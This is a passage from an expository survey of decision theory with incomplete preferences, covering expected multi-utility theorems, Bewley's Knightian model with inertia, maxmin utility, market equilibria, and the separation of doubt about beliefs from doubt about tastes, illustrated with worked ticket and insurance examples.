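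The other repair keeps the preference and gives up compactness. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that every preference covered by the 2004 theorem has a representing set made up entirely of Aumann utilities. When there are finitely many prizes, Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give a short construction of such a set. They replace each function u with all the functions u + εw, where w is an Aumann utility and ε is any positive number. Each new function is an Aumann utility, because a strictly preferred lottery has a higher expected value of w and at least as high an expected value of u. The new set also represents the same preference. If p is at least as good as q, its expected value is at least as high under both u and w, and therefore under u + εw. Conversely, if p is at least as good as q under u + εw for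 every positive ε, it is also at least as good under u.

With v as the Aumann utility, the function x/100 for a = 1 becomes x/100 + εv(x). Under this function, the expected utility of $50 exceeds that of the ticket by about 0.098ε. The ticket still has higher expected utility than $49 whenever ε is below about 0.11, so the new set does not make $49 preferable to the ticket. Evren's impossibility result does not apply, because the functions with ε = 0 are limits of functions in the set but are not in it themselves.

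### Beyond compact prize spaces

Shapley and Baucells had used a purely algebraic approach in *Multiperson utility* (1998), an early version of Baucells and Shapley (2008). They worked with mixtures alone and needed no notion of distance between prizes, but they assumed instead that the cone of improvements was "proper", which means roughly that it has an interior. Dubra and colleagues objected that it was hard to see what assumption about preferences would justify this. They also pointed out that the linear functions in such a representation need not be expected utilities.

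McCarthy and colleagues answer the first objection by translating properness into a condition on preferences, namely that at least one preference is so strong that no other is infinitely stronger. In the ticket example, the preference for $100 over $0 is strong enough. If s and t are any lotteries over these sums and s is preferred to t, an even chance of $100 or t is at least as good as an even chance of $0 or s, because getting $100 instead of nothing makes up for getting t instead of s. The same holds whenever there is a best prize and a worst prize.

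McCarthy and colleagues study preferences on mixture spaces, which are sets whose elements one can mix in any proportion. Lotteries and acts are examples. Besides independence, they assume the stronger of Aumann's two Archimedean conditions. If the space has countable dimension, these two assumptions guarantee a representation by a set of linear functions. Every space of uncountable dimension has a preference that satisfies both assumptions but has no such representation.

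An example adapted from theirs, which they base on work by Victor Klee from 1953, shows what goes wrong. The prizes are a medal, a blank and uncountably many different stamps. For every positive whole number m and every choice of m stamps, a person finds the following lottery at least as good as the blank: the medal with probability m/(m + 1), and otherwise one of the m stamps, each equally likely. With nine stamps, the chance of the medal is 90 percent. Her only other preferences are those that follow from these by independence and transitivity, so she cannot rank the medal against the blank.

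Every utility function that respects these preferences ranks the medal at least as high as the blank. We can set the blank's utility to 0. Because there are uncountably many stamps, infinitely many of them have utilities no greater than some number N. If the lottery uses m of those stamps, they add at most N/(m + 1) to its expected utility. As m grows, this amount approaches zero and the chance of the medal approaches 1, so the medal's utility cannot be negative. Therefore no set of these functions can represent her indecision.

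The difficulty disappears if there are only countably many stamps. We can number the stamps, give stamp i a utility of i², and give the medal a utility of −1. Any m different stamps include one whose number is at least m, so their utilities add up to at least m², which is just enough to offset the medal. This utility function is consistent with all her preferences and puts the medal below the blank.

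McCarthy and colleagues also prove that their two assumptions suffice in any dimension if there is a countable list of preferences such that every other preference is at most finitely many times as strong as one on the list. This extends Shapley and Baucells's result, which required a list with a single entry.

Dubra and colleagues asked in 2004 whether their theorem still holds for simple lotteries, which each have finitely many prizes, when the set of possible prizes is arbitrary. Leonetti (2025), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, proves that the theorem holds when the set of possible prizes is finite or countably infinite and can fail whenever the set is uncountable.

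This does not contradict the 2004 theorem, even though there are uncountably many sums from $0 to $100. Leonetti explains that the two results use different notions of convergence. In his main theorems, a sequence of lotteries converges only if its expected utility converges under every function on the prizes, including functions that jump or have no upper bound. Fewer sequences meet this standard, so his continuity axiom is weaker and allows stranger preferences. As m grows, the lotteries over the medal and the stamps get closer to a sure medal. If the prizes formed a compact metric space, the axiom of Dubra and colleagues would therefore require her to find the medal at least as good as the blank. Under Leonetti's standard these lotteries do not converge to the medal, because their expected utility under a function like i² can stay away from the medal's utility.

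Leonetti can also require convergence only for bounded functions. More sequences then converge, so the continuity axiom becomes more demanding, and for countable sets of prizes the theorem yields a set of bounded utilities. The continuity axiom of Dubra and colleagues lets both lotteries in a comparison vary at once. When McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 2021, it was not known whether the theorem of Dubra and colleagues still holds under a weaker axiom that lets only one lottery vary.

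### Combining the preferences of several people

Baucells and Shapley studied groups as well as individuals. In their model, each member has complete preferences, but a coalition may be unable to rank some options. If two coalitions with no members in common both prefer x to y, their union must too. Suppose every pair of members also has complete preferences, which fixes the weight of one member's utility relative to the other's. Under some further conditions, the whole group then has complete preferences, and its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

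Kurata and Nakamura consider a group whose members are themselves undecided. Each person has a set of utility functions, and so does a social planner who must combine their preferences. The usual Pareto principle requires the planner to find p at least as good as q whenever everyone does. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that every function in the planner's set must then be a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set.

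This still allows the planner to be more decisive than anyone in the group. Suppose two people both have the unsettled a, and the planner uses only x^0.75. The planner satisfies the Pareto principle but ranks the ticket above $35, although neither person finds the ticket at least as good as $35. Kurata and Nakamura therefore add a second principle, which this planner violates: if nobody finds p at least as good as q, the planner must not do so either.

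They prove that the second principle holds if and only if, for every way of picking one function from each person's set, the planner's set contains some weighted sum of the functions picked. (The theorem assumes finitely many prizes, two of which everyone ranks the same way under every function, as with $100 and $0.) If everyone has the same set, the two principles together require the planner to have that set too, apart from the choice of zero and unit for each function. But some of the weights may be zero, so a planner who copies one person's set and ignores everyone else satisfies both principles.

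## How does Bewley's theory handle unknown probabilities?

Bewley represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability measures. She prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every measure in the set. Her tastes are settled, so a single utility function is enough.

### From Knight's distinction to a set of probabilities

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses keep making profits when, according to classical theory, perfect competition should eliminate them. He attributed these profits to uncertainty, arguing that the entrepreneur's function is to make investments whose chances of success nobody can measure.

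In standard expected utility theory, anyone who satisfies all of the Anscombe–Aumann axioms has an exact degree of belief about every state, so she treats the unknown success of a new product just as she would treat a gamble with known odds. To separate the two cases, Bewley dropped the completeness axiom in a paper he first circulated in 1986 and published as *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002). A set of probability measures then represents a person's beliefs, and she faces risk if the set contains one measure and uncertainty if it contains several. Bewley also added a behavioural assumption called inertia, which does not follow from the axioms.

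### The axioms and the theorem

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give a convenient version of the theorem. The preference relation ≽ over acts is reflexive and transitive, and the person strictly prefers at least one act to another. The relation also satisfies four further axioms:

- Completeness for lotteries: she can rank any two acts that each give the same lottery in every state.
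- Independence: the standard axiom, with acts in place of lotteries.
- Monotonicity: if the lottery that f gives is at least as good as the lottery that g gives in every state, then f ≽ g.
- Continuity: if mixtures of f and g are at least as good as h for a converging sequence of weights, the mixture with the limiting weight is too. The same holds when h is at least as good as the mixtures.

A preference relation satisfies these conditions if and only if there are a utility function u, which is not constant, and a closed and convex set Π of probability measures such that

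f ≽ g exactly when Σ π(s)U(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)U(g(s)) for every π in Π,

where U(f(s)) is again the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) The set Π is unique, and u is unique apart from its zero and unit.

Bewley's own theorem concerns strict preference, which requires a higher expected utility under every measure in Π. In the version of Gilboa and colleagues, a person strictly prefers f to g if f is at least as good under every measure and better under at least one. The two versions differ only in how they treat ties, as do Evren's alternative and the theorem of Dubra and colleagues.

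The theorem derives Π from preferences and does not require it to match any body of evidence. Gilboa and colleagues interpret the relation as the preferences that a person could convince others are right. But they add that what counts as hard evidence is subjective, like the choice of a significance level in statistics. Two people with the same weather records could therefore have different sets Π.

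### Why one utility function is enough

The person can rank all lotteries, and her ranking satisfies the other standard axioms, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem gives a single utility function u. If her preferences required two utility functions that disagreed about some pair of lotteries, she could not rank that pair, which the first axiom rules out.

This lets us replace every act with a list of utilities, one for each state. Suppose the ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and set u($100) = 1 and u($0) = 0. If utility is linear in money, the ticket becomes (1, 0) and a sure $45 becomes (0.45, 0.45). By monotonicity, she is indifferent between any two acts with the same list. By independence, her preference between two acts depends only on the difference between their lists, which is (0.55, −0.45) for the ticket minus the sure $45. The differences that count as improvements form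 a cone, as they did for lotteries.

Monotonicity also implies that the cone contains every list without negative entries. A plane that has the whole cone on one side must therefore give each state a weight of zero or more. Dividing these weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and Π is the set of all probability measures obtained this way.

Proving that the cone is closed is easier here than in the work of Dubra and colleagues, where it is the hard step. A gain in every state remains a gain in every state after any small enough change, so the cone has an interior. Gilboa and colleagues show that the mild continuity axiom is then enough.

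The set Π is also easier to identify than a set of utility functions, because probabilities must add up to one and so cannot be rescaled freely, as utility functions can. But this theorem too attaches no weights to the members of the set, so it does not imply that a chance of 0.5 is more plausible than a chance of 0.4.

### The ticket with an unknown chance

In this version of the earlier example, the ticket wins if it rains. The person, with a still fixed at 1, can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. Because there are only two states, rain and no rain, Π is this interval. She prefers the ticket to any sum below $40, prefers any sum above $60 to the ticket, and cannot rank the ticket against any sum in between.

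If the sum of money is exactly $40, the ticket is exactly as good as the money when the chance of winning is 0.4, and better when the chance is higher. She strictly prefers the ticket in Gilboa and colleagues' version of the theory, but not in Bewley's.

To compare two acts that depend only on whether it rains, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is linear in the chance of rain, so an act that is better at both 0.4 and 0.6 is better at every chance in between. Checking only the two extreme values of a was not enough in the last section, as lotteries A and B showed.

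In Bewley's theory, a person compares acts at each probability she considers possible, rather than comparing their ranges of value. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is then worth between $40 and $60, and a second ticket that pays $101 if it rains is worth between $40.40 and $60.60. The ranges overlap almost entirely, but she prefers the second ticket because it is worth more at every chance of rain she considers possible. A third ticket that pays $100 if it does not rain is also worth between $40 and $60. She cannot rank it against the first because it is worth more if the chance of rain is below 50% and less if the chance is above 50%.

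An observer can find the interval without knowing her attitude to risk by offering her tickets that pay the same $100 with known chances. She prefers the rain ticket to any ticket with a known chance below 40 percent, and prefers any ticket with a known chance above 60 percent to the rain ticket. Offering her sums of money would reveal the interval less directly, because if a were 0.5, the same beliefs would make the rain ticket incomparable to sums between $16 and $36.

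### Inertia is a separate assumption

Suppose the person has no ticket and someone offers her one for $50. The axioms imply that she prefers neither buying it nor keeping her money. Buying the ticket, refusing it and tossing a coin to decide are all compatible with her preferences.

Bewley's inertia assumption determines the choice by making one option the status quo, which the decision maker gives up only for something she strictly prefers. Someone with cash therefore buys the ticket only below $40, someone who already has the ticket sells it only above $60, and neither trades at prices in between. The gap between the buying and selling prices comes from the axioms and inertia together. Most of Bewley's paper is about whether the assumption is rational and how to make it precise, and he proposed three versions of it.

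The case for inertia is that it prevents unmotivated bets. If a person cannot compare an alternative with what she already has, she has no reason, given her preferences, to switch, but also none to refuse. Inertia can also lead her to turn down two offers in succession that she would accept together, such as a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket at $49 each.

People often behave roughly this way. ISERP's *Incomplete Preferences, Stochastic Choice, And Time And Risk Preferences*, a description of a research award, notes that the most someone will pay for an object is often less than the least she will accept to go without it. This is only weak evidence for Bewley's theory, because loss aversion (giving losses more weight than gains) could produce the same gap in someone with complete preferences.

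*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) discusses an experiment that is more specific to uncertainty. Roca and colleagues (2006) gave each subject an option and then offered to exchange it for another. Subjects tended to keep the option they had, even when its chances were unknown and those of the alternative were known. Inertia would explain this choice, whereas a general dislike of unknown chances would have led them to exchange.

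Ortoleva also reverses the order of Bewley's argument. Bewley assumes incomplete preferences and inertia, whereas Ortoleva starts with a person's choices under each possible status quo and assumes a bias towards it. Together with versions of monotonicity, continuity and independence, this bias implies that she has a set Π of probability measures and leaves the status quo only for something better under every measure in it.

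Unlike Bewley's theory, Ortoleva's also covers choices without a status quo. In one version, a person with no status quo uses a single probability from the interior of Π. If that probability is 0.5, she values the ticket at $50 and chooses it over $45 when she has neither. If she already has the $45, she keeps it, and she buys the ticket only at prices below $40. An economist who assumed complete preferences and a chance of 0.5 would attribute the $40 limit to risk aversion and estimate a at about 0.76, when it is really 1. Ortoleva suggests that status quo bias could make investors look implausibly averse to risk in this way.

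### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed another way to use a set of probabilities. In their theory, called maxmin expected utility, a person values each act at its lowest expected utility under any measure in Π. The ticket is then worth exactly $40 to her. She prefers it to $35 and prefers $45 to it, so she has no gaps in her preferences.

Completeness comes at the expense of independence. A maxmin person values the rain ticket and the no-rain ticket at $40 each, so she is indifferent between them. Their half-and-half mixture does not depend on the weather and is worth $50, so she prefers it to both. Independence would require the mixture to be exactly as good as either ticket. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore assume independence only for mixtures with an act that gives the same lottery in every state, because such mixtures do not offset one uncertain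 outcome with another. (The two theories are compatible: under a suitable assumption of caution, the maxmin ranking fills the gaps in Bewley's.)

Maxmin and Bewley's theory with inertia imply the same trades for someone who starts with cash. She buys a ticket only below $40, and she issues one, promising to pay $100 if it rains, only above $60. The theories differ when she already has a ticket. Under maxmin she sells it for anything above $40, while under Bewley's theory with inertia she sells only above $60.

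Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, use a formula that makes the difference clear. Where maxmin takes the lowest expected utility of an option x, they take the lowest expected gain over the status quo ω:

min over π in Π of E_π[u(x) − u(ω)].

A person who sells her ticket for $50 expects to gain $10 if the chance of rain is 0.4 and to lose $10 if it is 0.6. Her lowest expected gain is −$10, so she does not sell. Dana and Riedel show that if everyone in a market maximises this formula, the resulting equilibrium also satisfies Bewley's inertia assumption.

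### Trade and prices in financial markets

Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, study a market in which everyone has Bewley preferences over consumption that depends on the state. They find that uncertainty leaves equilibrium prices and allocations indeterminate, whatever people own at the start.

Suppose, for example, that one trader has the rain ticket, another has cash, and both value money linearly. If both believe that the chance of rain is exactly 0.5, the equilibrium price of the ticket is $50. At any other price, both would want to buy or both would want to sell. If instead they believe only that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then at any price between $40 and $60 neither strictly prefers any trade to what she has. Every price in that range is therefore an equilibrium price, and either trader may end up with the ticket. With inertia, the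 ticket stays where it is, because the owner will sell only for more than $60 and the other trader will buy only for less than $40.

Dana and Riedel explain why there are usually infinitely many equilibria. If each person is assigned any single probability measure from their set, an equilibrium among people with those exact beliefs is also an equilibrium among the people with Bewley preferences. Conversely, if everyone's consumption stays safely above zero, every Bewley equilibrium arises this way. *Pareto Optimality and Indeterminancy of General Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (2018) establishes a similar equivalence that also covers incomplete markets, in which people cannot trade claims on every state.

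Rigotti and Shannon prove that equilibria vary continuously with the underlying conditions, so a little uncertainty does not disrupt a market, even when equilibrium is indeterminate. If the two traders' interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.51, for instance, the price must lie between $49 and $51. All equilibria in their model are also efficient, meaning that no other allocation would be better for everyone. But *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium* points out that this holds for a very particular market, in which people trade only claims on states, and only once.

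Rigotti and Shannon also give conditions under which people do not trade some assets at all. Dana and Riedel give an insurance example in which total income is the same in every state, so people could remove all individual risk by pooling their incomes. With inertia, people fully insure against known risks in every equilibrium, but if uncertainty is large enough, they do not fully insure against it. In one type of equilibrium, the market for insurance against uncertainty breaks down completely. People with maxmin preferences and at least one probability measure in common would fully insure against both known risks and uncertainty.

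Suppose a = 0.75. One farmer earns $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another earns $100 only if it does not rain. By sharing, each could have a sure $50. If the chance of rain were known to be 0.5, both would agree, because the sure $50 has a utility of about 0.595 (with the utility of $100 set at 1) and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. But if the chance of rain could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the first farmer has to consider a chance of 0.6, at which her uncertain income has an expected utility of 0.6, slightly more than that of the sure $50. She therefore does not strictly prefer the sure $50, and inertia prevents the deal. The second farmer refuses for the same reason.

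They could still agree on partial insurance. If each promises to pay the other $30 in her own good state, each has $70 in that state and $30 in the other. Both prefer this to their original incomes at every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Their refusal of full insurance depends on their aversion to risk as well as on inertia and uncertainty. If a were 0.5, the sure $50 would have a utility of about 0.707, and both would accept it.

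### Weaker versions of unanimity

Under Bewley's rule, one dissenting measure in Π is enough to prevent a preference, however small the loss it predicts. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, considers a central banker whose economic advisers disagree. Some predict a large gain from a change of policy, and others predict a very small loss. Bewley's rule tells the banker not to change policy. Faro instead allows the banker to tolerate a predicted loss of up to η(π) from an adviser with beliefs π:

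f ≽ g exactly when E_π[u(f)] + η(π) ≥ E_π[u(g)] for every π.

At least one π has a tolerance of zero, and the banker ignores any π whose tolerance is infinite. Bewley's theory is the special case in which every tolerance is either zero or infinite.

Suppose the person in the earlier example, who values money linearly, tolerates no loss at a chance of 0.5. Her tolerance rises evenly to $5 at 0.4 and at 0.6, and she ignores all chances outside that interval. The sums she cannot rank against the ticket then lie between $45 and $55, rather than between $40 and $60.

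This flexibility means that her preferences may not be transitive, because small losses can add up. Consider a milder ticket that pays $75 if it rains and $25 if it does not. If the chance of rain is 0.4, its expected value is $5 less than a sure $50. She tolerates that loss, so she finds the milder ticket at least as good as the $50. For the same reason, she finds the original ticket at least as good as the milder one. But at the same chance of rain, the original ticket's expected value is $10 less than the sure $50. That is more than she tolerates, so she does not find the original ticket at least as good as the $50. Faro shows that even cycles of strict preference are possible. Adding either transitivity or the full independence axiom to his other axioms gives Bewley's theory, and adding completeness gives standard expected utility with a single probability measure.

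Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a different generalisation, building on work by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper (2011). A person with generalised Bewley preferences has several sets of probability measures, and finds act f at least as good as act g if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every measure in at least one set. These preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity, and they are complete for lotteries but not necessarily for acts. Transitivity has to hold only when one of the two comparisons is obvious, meaning that one act is at least as good as the other in every state.

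For example, suppose the person consults two groups of forecasters, and the support of either group is enough for her to form a preference. One group puts the chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.55, and the other between 0.45 and 0.6. She prefers the ticket to any sum below $45 because the second group supports that choice, and she prefers any sum above $55 to the ticket because the first group does. Bewley's rule, applied to all the forecasters together, would leave her undecided from $40 to $60.

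If the two groups' intervals do not overlap, the rule may rank each of two options at least as good as the other. With intervals from 0.4 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.6, the first group finds $46 at least as good as the ticket, and the second finds the ticket at least as good as $54. The person accepts both judgements, although $54 is better than $46. If each set contains a single measure, she can compare everything, but her preferences are generally not transitive.

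Nakamura and Yanagita show how to avoid either problem by combining this rule with its mirror image, under which f is at least as good as g if every set contains at least one measure that supports this ranking. Requiring only one of the rules to favour f ensures completeness, while requiring both prevents reversals such as the one between $46 and $54.

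## How can doubt about beliefs be separated from doubt about tastes?

A person who cannot rank the rain ticket against $45 may be unsure how likely rain is, how much risk she wants to bear, or both. Two comparisons from the earlier examples separate these doubts. Comparing the rain ticket with tickets that have known chances tests only her beliefs, and comparing a sure sum with a ticket that has a known chance tests only her tastes. Theories that allow for both kinds of doubt make this idea precise and show which assumptions it requires.

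### One belief and many utilities

Bewley's model describes someone with settled tastes and unsettled beliefs. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, axiomatise the opposite case. The person has one probability measure π and a set U of utility functions, and she finds act f at least as good as act g exactly when

Σ π(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every u in U,

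where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of f(s) under u. Economists call this single-prior expected multi-utility, "prior" being a statistician's word for a belief that someone starts with.

Besides independence and continuity, the model needs the reduction axiom. For every act f, there must be weights α(s) on the states, adding up to one, such that the decision maker is indifferent between f and the lottery Σ α(s)f(s) over the same results. For the rain ticket, this means that a ticket with some exact known chance of winning is just as good to her. Someone who can say only that the chance of rain lies between 0.4 and 0.6 has no such exact chance, so she violates the axiom whatever her tastes.

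Reduction also rules out prizes whose value depends on the state. Suppose someone prefers an umbrella to sunglasses if it rains, and the reverse if it does not. An act that gives her the umbrella in the rain and the sunglasses in dry weather is better than any lottery over the two whose odds do not depend on the weather, so no weights make the lottery as good as the act.

The measure π is unique, and U is unique in the same sense as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. Since π turns every act into a lottery, the model's predictions are the same as those of the earlier theory of risk.

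### Either doubt, but not both

Ok and colleagues also show that, under independence and continuity, a single partial completeness property holds if and only if a person's preferences fit either Bewley's model or the single-prior one. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) notes that the set of prizes need not be finite and can be any compact metric space.

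Bewley's model and the single-prior model are complete over different parts of the options. In Bewley's, a person can rank all lotteries. In the single-prior model, she can rank the rain ticket against every ticket that pays $100 with a known chance. If she has doubts about both her beliefs and her tastes, she can do neither.

A weaker form of reduction holds in both the single-prior model and Bewley's model but can fail when the two are combined. It requires only that, for every act f, some weights α make the lottery Σ α(s)f(s) at least as good as f. In the single-prior model, the weights π satisfy this condition. In Bewley's model, the decision maker can rank the lotteries that f gives in different states, so putting all the weight on the best one satisfies it.

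Suppose a person considers every a from 0.5 to 1 and every chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. An act gives her $35 if it rains and the even-chance ticket if it does not. The replacement lottery gives $35 with probability α and the ticket otherwise. At a = 0.5, the $35 is the better result, and the act may deliver it with a probability as high as 0.6, so α must be at least 0.6. At a = 1, the ticket is the better result, and the act may deliver it with a probability as high as 0.6, so α can be at most 0.4. No α satisfies both requirements, because her tastes do not determine which result is better and her beliefs do not determine the exact chance of rain.

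The insurance buyer who is unsure both of her health and of how much risk to bear therefore falls outside the theorem.

### A set of pairs

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow for both doubts. A set Φ of pairs, each made up of a probability measure and a utility function, represents the person's preferences. She strictly prefers f to g exactly when

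Σ π(s)u(f(s)) > Σ π(s)u(g(s)) for every pair (π, u) in Φ.

This is the multi-prior expected multi-utility representation. In an important special case, Φ contains every pair of a belief π from a set Π and a utility u from a set U. With five beliefs and four utilities, for example, a preference must hold under all twenty pairs.

The table gives the sure sum that is as good as the rain ticket for various pairs. If π is the chance of rain, this sum is 100 × π^(1/a) dollars.

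| Chance of rain | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $16 | $40 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $50 |
| 0.6 | $36 | $60 |

The middle row gives the earlier range for doubt about tastes alone, $25 to $50, and the last column gives the earlier range for doubt about beliefs alone, $40 to $60. If the person has both doubts and combines every belief with every taste, the range is $16 to $60.

The pairing of beliefs with utilities makes a great difference. Suppose two committees each have two members and prefer one option to another only when both members do. On the first committee, the cautious member (a = 0.5) puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and the risk-neutral member (a = 1) puts it at 0.6. On the second, they swap beliefs. The members of the first committee value the rain ticket at $16 and $60, so the committee cannot rank it against any sure amount in between. The members of the second value it at $36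 and $40. Both committees contain the same two beliefs and the same two utilities, but the first committee's range is eleven times as wide as the second's.

Both simpler models are special cases. In Bewley's, U contains a single function, and in the single-prior model, Π contains a single measure. U contains a single function when strict preferences between lotteries are negatively transitive, meaning that if she does not prefer p to q and does not prefer q to r, she does not prefer p to r. The person with the unsettled a violates this condition in the small-improvement case, with $36 as p, the even-chance ticket as q and $35 as r. Galaabaatar and Karni also provide new axioms for both special cases.

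The product form, in which every belief combines with every utility, has a simple test. Each belief π turns an act f into a lottery that gives the result f(s) with probability π(s). If a person's preferences have the product form, she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers f's lottery to g's under every belief in Π. The converse also holds, because the test requires all her utilities to rank f's lottery above g's under each belief.

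The second committee fails the test. Both members prefer $45 to the rain ticket. But if the chance of rain is 0.6, the rain ticket becomes a 60 percent ticket. The cautious member values that at $36 and the risk-neutral member at $60, so the committee cannot rank it against $45. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, observed that the product form arises naturally when people assess probabilities and utilities separately, but lacked a compelling axiomatic basis. Galaabaatar and Karni later supplied one, and Karni and Vierø build their measures of incompleteness on it.

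The product form assumes that beliefs and tastes are not linked, which is not obviously true of a single person. Someone who takes her bold and gloomy moods equally seriously may be more optimistic about the odds when she is also more willing to take risks. Her pairs of beliefs and tastes would then look like those of the first committee.

### Why start from strict preference?

Galaabaatar and Karni take strict preference as the basic relation and define weak preference from it. This avoids a difficulty that David Schmeidler discovered in a 1971 theorem. Giarlotta and Watson (2020) call the theorem striking because its assumptions seem to have nothing to do with whether a person can rank everything.

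Schmeidler proved that, under certain conditions, a person's preferences must be complete. The theorem assumes that weak preference is reflexive and transitive, that the person strictly prefers at least one option to another, and that the space of options is connected, which means that it does not fall into separate pieces. It also assumes two kinds of continuity. Weak preferences are preserved in the limit, so the options at least as good as any given one form a closed set, as do the options it is at least as good as. Strict preferences are preserved under small changes, so the options strictly better than a given one form an open set, as do those strictly worse.

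For example, the person whose value of a is unsettled prefers the ticket with a known even chance to every sum below $25 but cannot rank it against sums slightly above $25.

- Because weak preferences survive in the limit, she finds the ticket at least as good as $25.
- She cannot strictly prefer it to $25, because she would then also prefer it to a sum slightly above $25.
- If she finds the ticket at least as good as $25 but does not strictly prefer it, she must find $25 at least as good as the ticket. She is therefore indifferent between them.
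- The same reasoning at the other end of the range makes her indifferent between the ticket and $50.
- By transitivity, she is indifferent between $25 and $50, which is absurd.

Anyone who wants to allow incomplete preferences has to reject one of these steps. Dubra and colleagues reject the second, because in their theory she strictly prefers the ticket to $25.

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) prove a related result for options that a person can mix. If two continuity conditions hold, the Archimedean one and a closedness condition on mixtures, a person's preferences are transitive if and only if they are complete. They also remark that no observation could in principle refute either continuity condition. This makes the result uncomfortable, since two untestable technical assumptions together settle a substantive question about whether people can rank any two options.

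Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, traced the problem to the third step. As Karni and Vierø summarise his argument, under the usual definition a person weakly prefers one option to another whenever they do not strictly prefer the second to the first. Someone who cannot rank the ticket against $35 then counts as finding each at least as good as the other, so the definition does not distinguish indecision from indifference.

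Galaabaatar and Karni instead define f as weakly preferred to g if every option strictly preferred to f is also strictly preferred to g. Anything better than the ticket at every a is also better than $25 at every a, so she weakly prefers the ticket to $25. She does not weakly prefer $25 to the ticket, because she strictly prefers $30 to $25 but not to the ticket. The third step is therefore no longer valid, and both kinds of continuity can hold without completeness. Karni shows that the new definition agrees with the customary one whenever preferences are complete.

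The drawback of this solution is that she now weakly prefers the ticket to $25, does not weakly prefer $25 to the ticket, and still does not strictly prefer the ticket. In everyday language this sounds like a contradiction, but for the ticket it arises only at the exact edge of the range, just like the difference between Evren's rule and that of Dubra and colleagues.

### Tastes that vary with the state

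A representation by pairs requires each utility function to apply in every state. In the standard theory, Anscombe and Aumann derive this from an axiom of state-independence. Under this axiom, if a person prefers lottery p to lottery q when the choice affects her outcome only in an event E, to which she gives positive probability, she must have the same preference when the choice affects her outcome only in another event F.

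Nau shows that this axiom becomes much weaker without completeness. It extends a person's preferences from one event to another, and an undecided person has few preferences to extend. Without completeness, the standard axioms therefore lead to a set of functions v(s, x) that may value a prize x differently in different states s. Nau proves that at least one of these functions must be the product of a probability and a utility, v(s, x) = π(s)u(x), but the others need not be.

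In a constructed example, the prizes are $100, nothing and an umbrella. A person considers three ways of judging them, and in all three, rain and dry weather are equally likely. On the first, the umbrella is worth as much as a 10 percent chance of $100 in any weather. On the second, it is worth a 90 percent chance in any weather. On the third, it is worth a 90 percent chance if it rains and a 10 percent chance if it does not. She finds one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on all three.

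The value of the umbrella ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 both in the rain and in dry weather, so her preferences between lotteries are the same in both and the usual axiom holds. But she strictly prefers "the umbrella if it rains, the even-chance ticket if not" to "the even-chance ticket if it rains, the umbrella if not", because the two acts have equal values under the first two ways of judging and values of 0.7 and 0.3 under the third. Under any pair with her probability of rain, the acts would have equal values, so no set of pairs represents her preferences.

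Riella's *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (2015) closes this gap with a condition called one-sided monotonicity. If the decision maker would find each lottery that act f might give, received for certain, at least as good as act g, then she must find f at least as good as g. This holds for any pair (π, u), because the expected utility of f is an average of the expected utilities of its lotteries.

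The person with the umbrella violates one-sided monotonicity. Let g give the umbrella if it rains and nothing otherwise. Under her three ways of judging, g is worth 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. The even-chance ticket is worth 0.5 under all three, and the umbrella for certain is worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. She therefore finds both the ticket and the umbrella at least as good as g. One-sided monotonicity requires that she also find the act that gives the ticket if it rains and the umbrella if not at least as good as g. She does not, because under the third way of judging that act is worth only 0.3, while g is worth 0.45.

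For a finite number of prizes, including a best and a worst one, Riella proves that a reflexive and transitive preference has a representation by pairs if and only if it satisfies independence, continuity and one-sided monotonicity. Ordinary monotonicity follows from these axioms. Suppose there are two states and f's lottery is at least as good as g's in each. Let h be the act that gives g's two lotteries in the opposite states. The half-and-half mixture of g and h gives the same lottery c in both states. By independence, each lottery in the half-and-half mixture of f and h is at least as good as c, so by one-sided monotonicity the whole mixture is too. Since the mixture of f and h is at least as good as the mixture of g and h, independence implies that f is at least as good as g.

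The proof of Riella's theorem follows the logic of the umbrella example. Independence and continuity lead to a closed and convex set of functions v(s, x), whose corners determine the whole preference. If some corner were not a pair, some plane would touch the set only at that corner or only at another non-pair corner very close by. The plane would correspond to two acts between which only functions near the point of contact give a reason to hesitate, and these acts would violate one-sided monotonicity. Every corner is therefore a pair, so these pairs represent the preference.

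Nau had solved this nine years earlier by strengthening state-independence. Suppose that some change to an act is an improvement, and remains one if the person also replaces lottery q with lottery p in the event E. Then the change must remain an improvement if she instead makes the replacement in any other event F, scaled down by the ratio of E's lowest probability to F's highest. The scaling ensures that, even in the worst case, a harmful replacement does no more harm in F than the unscaled one did in E.

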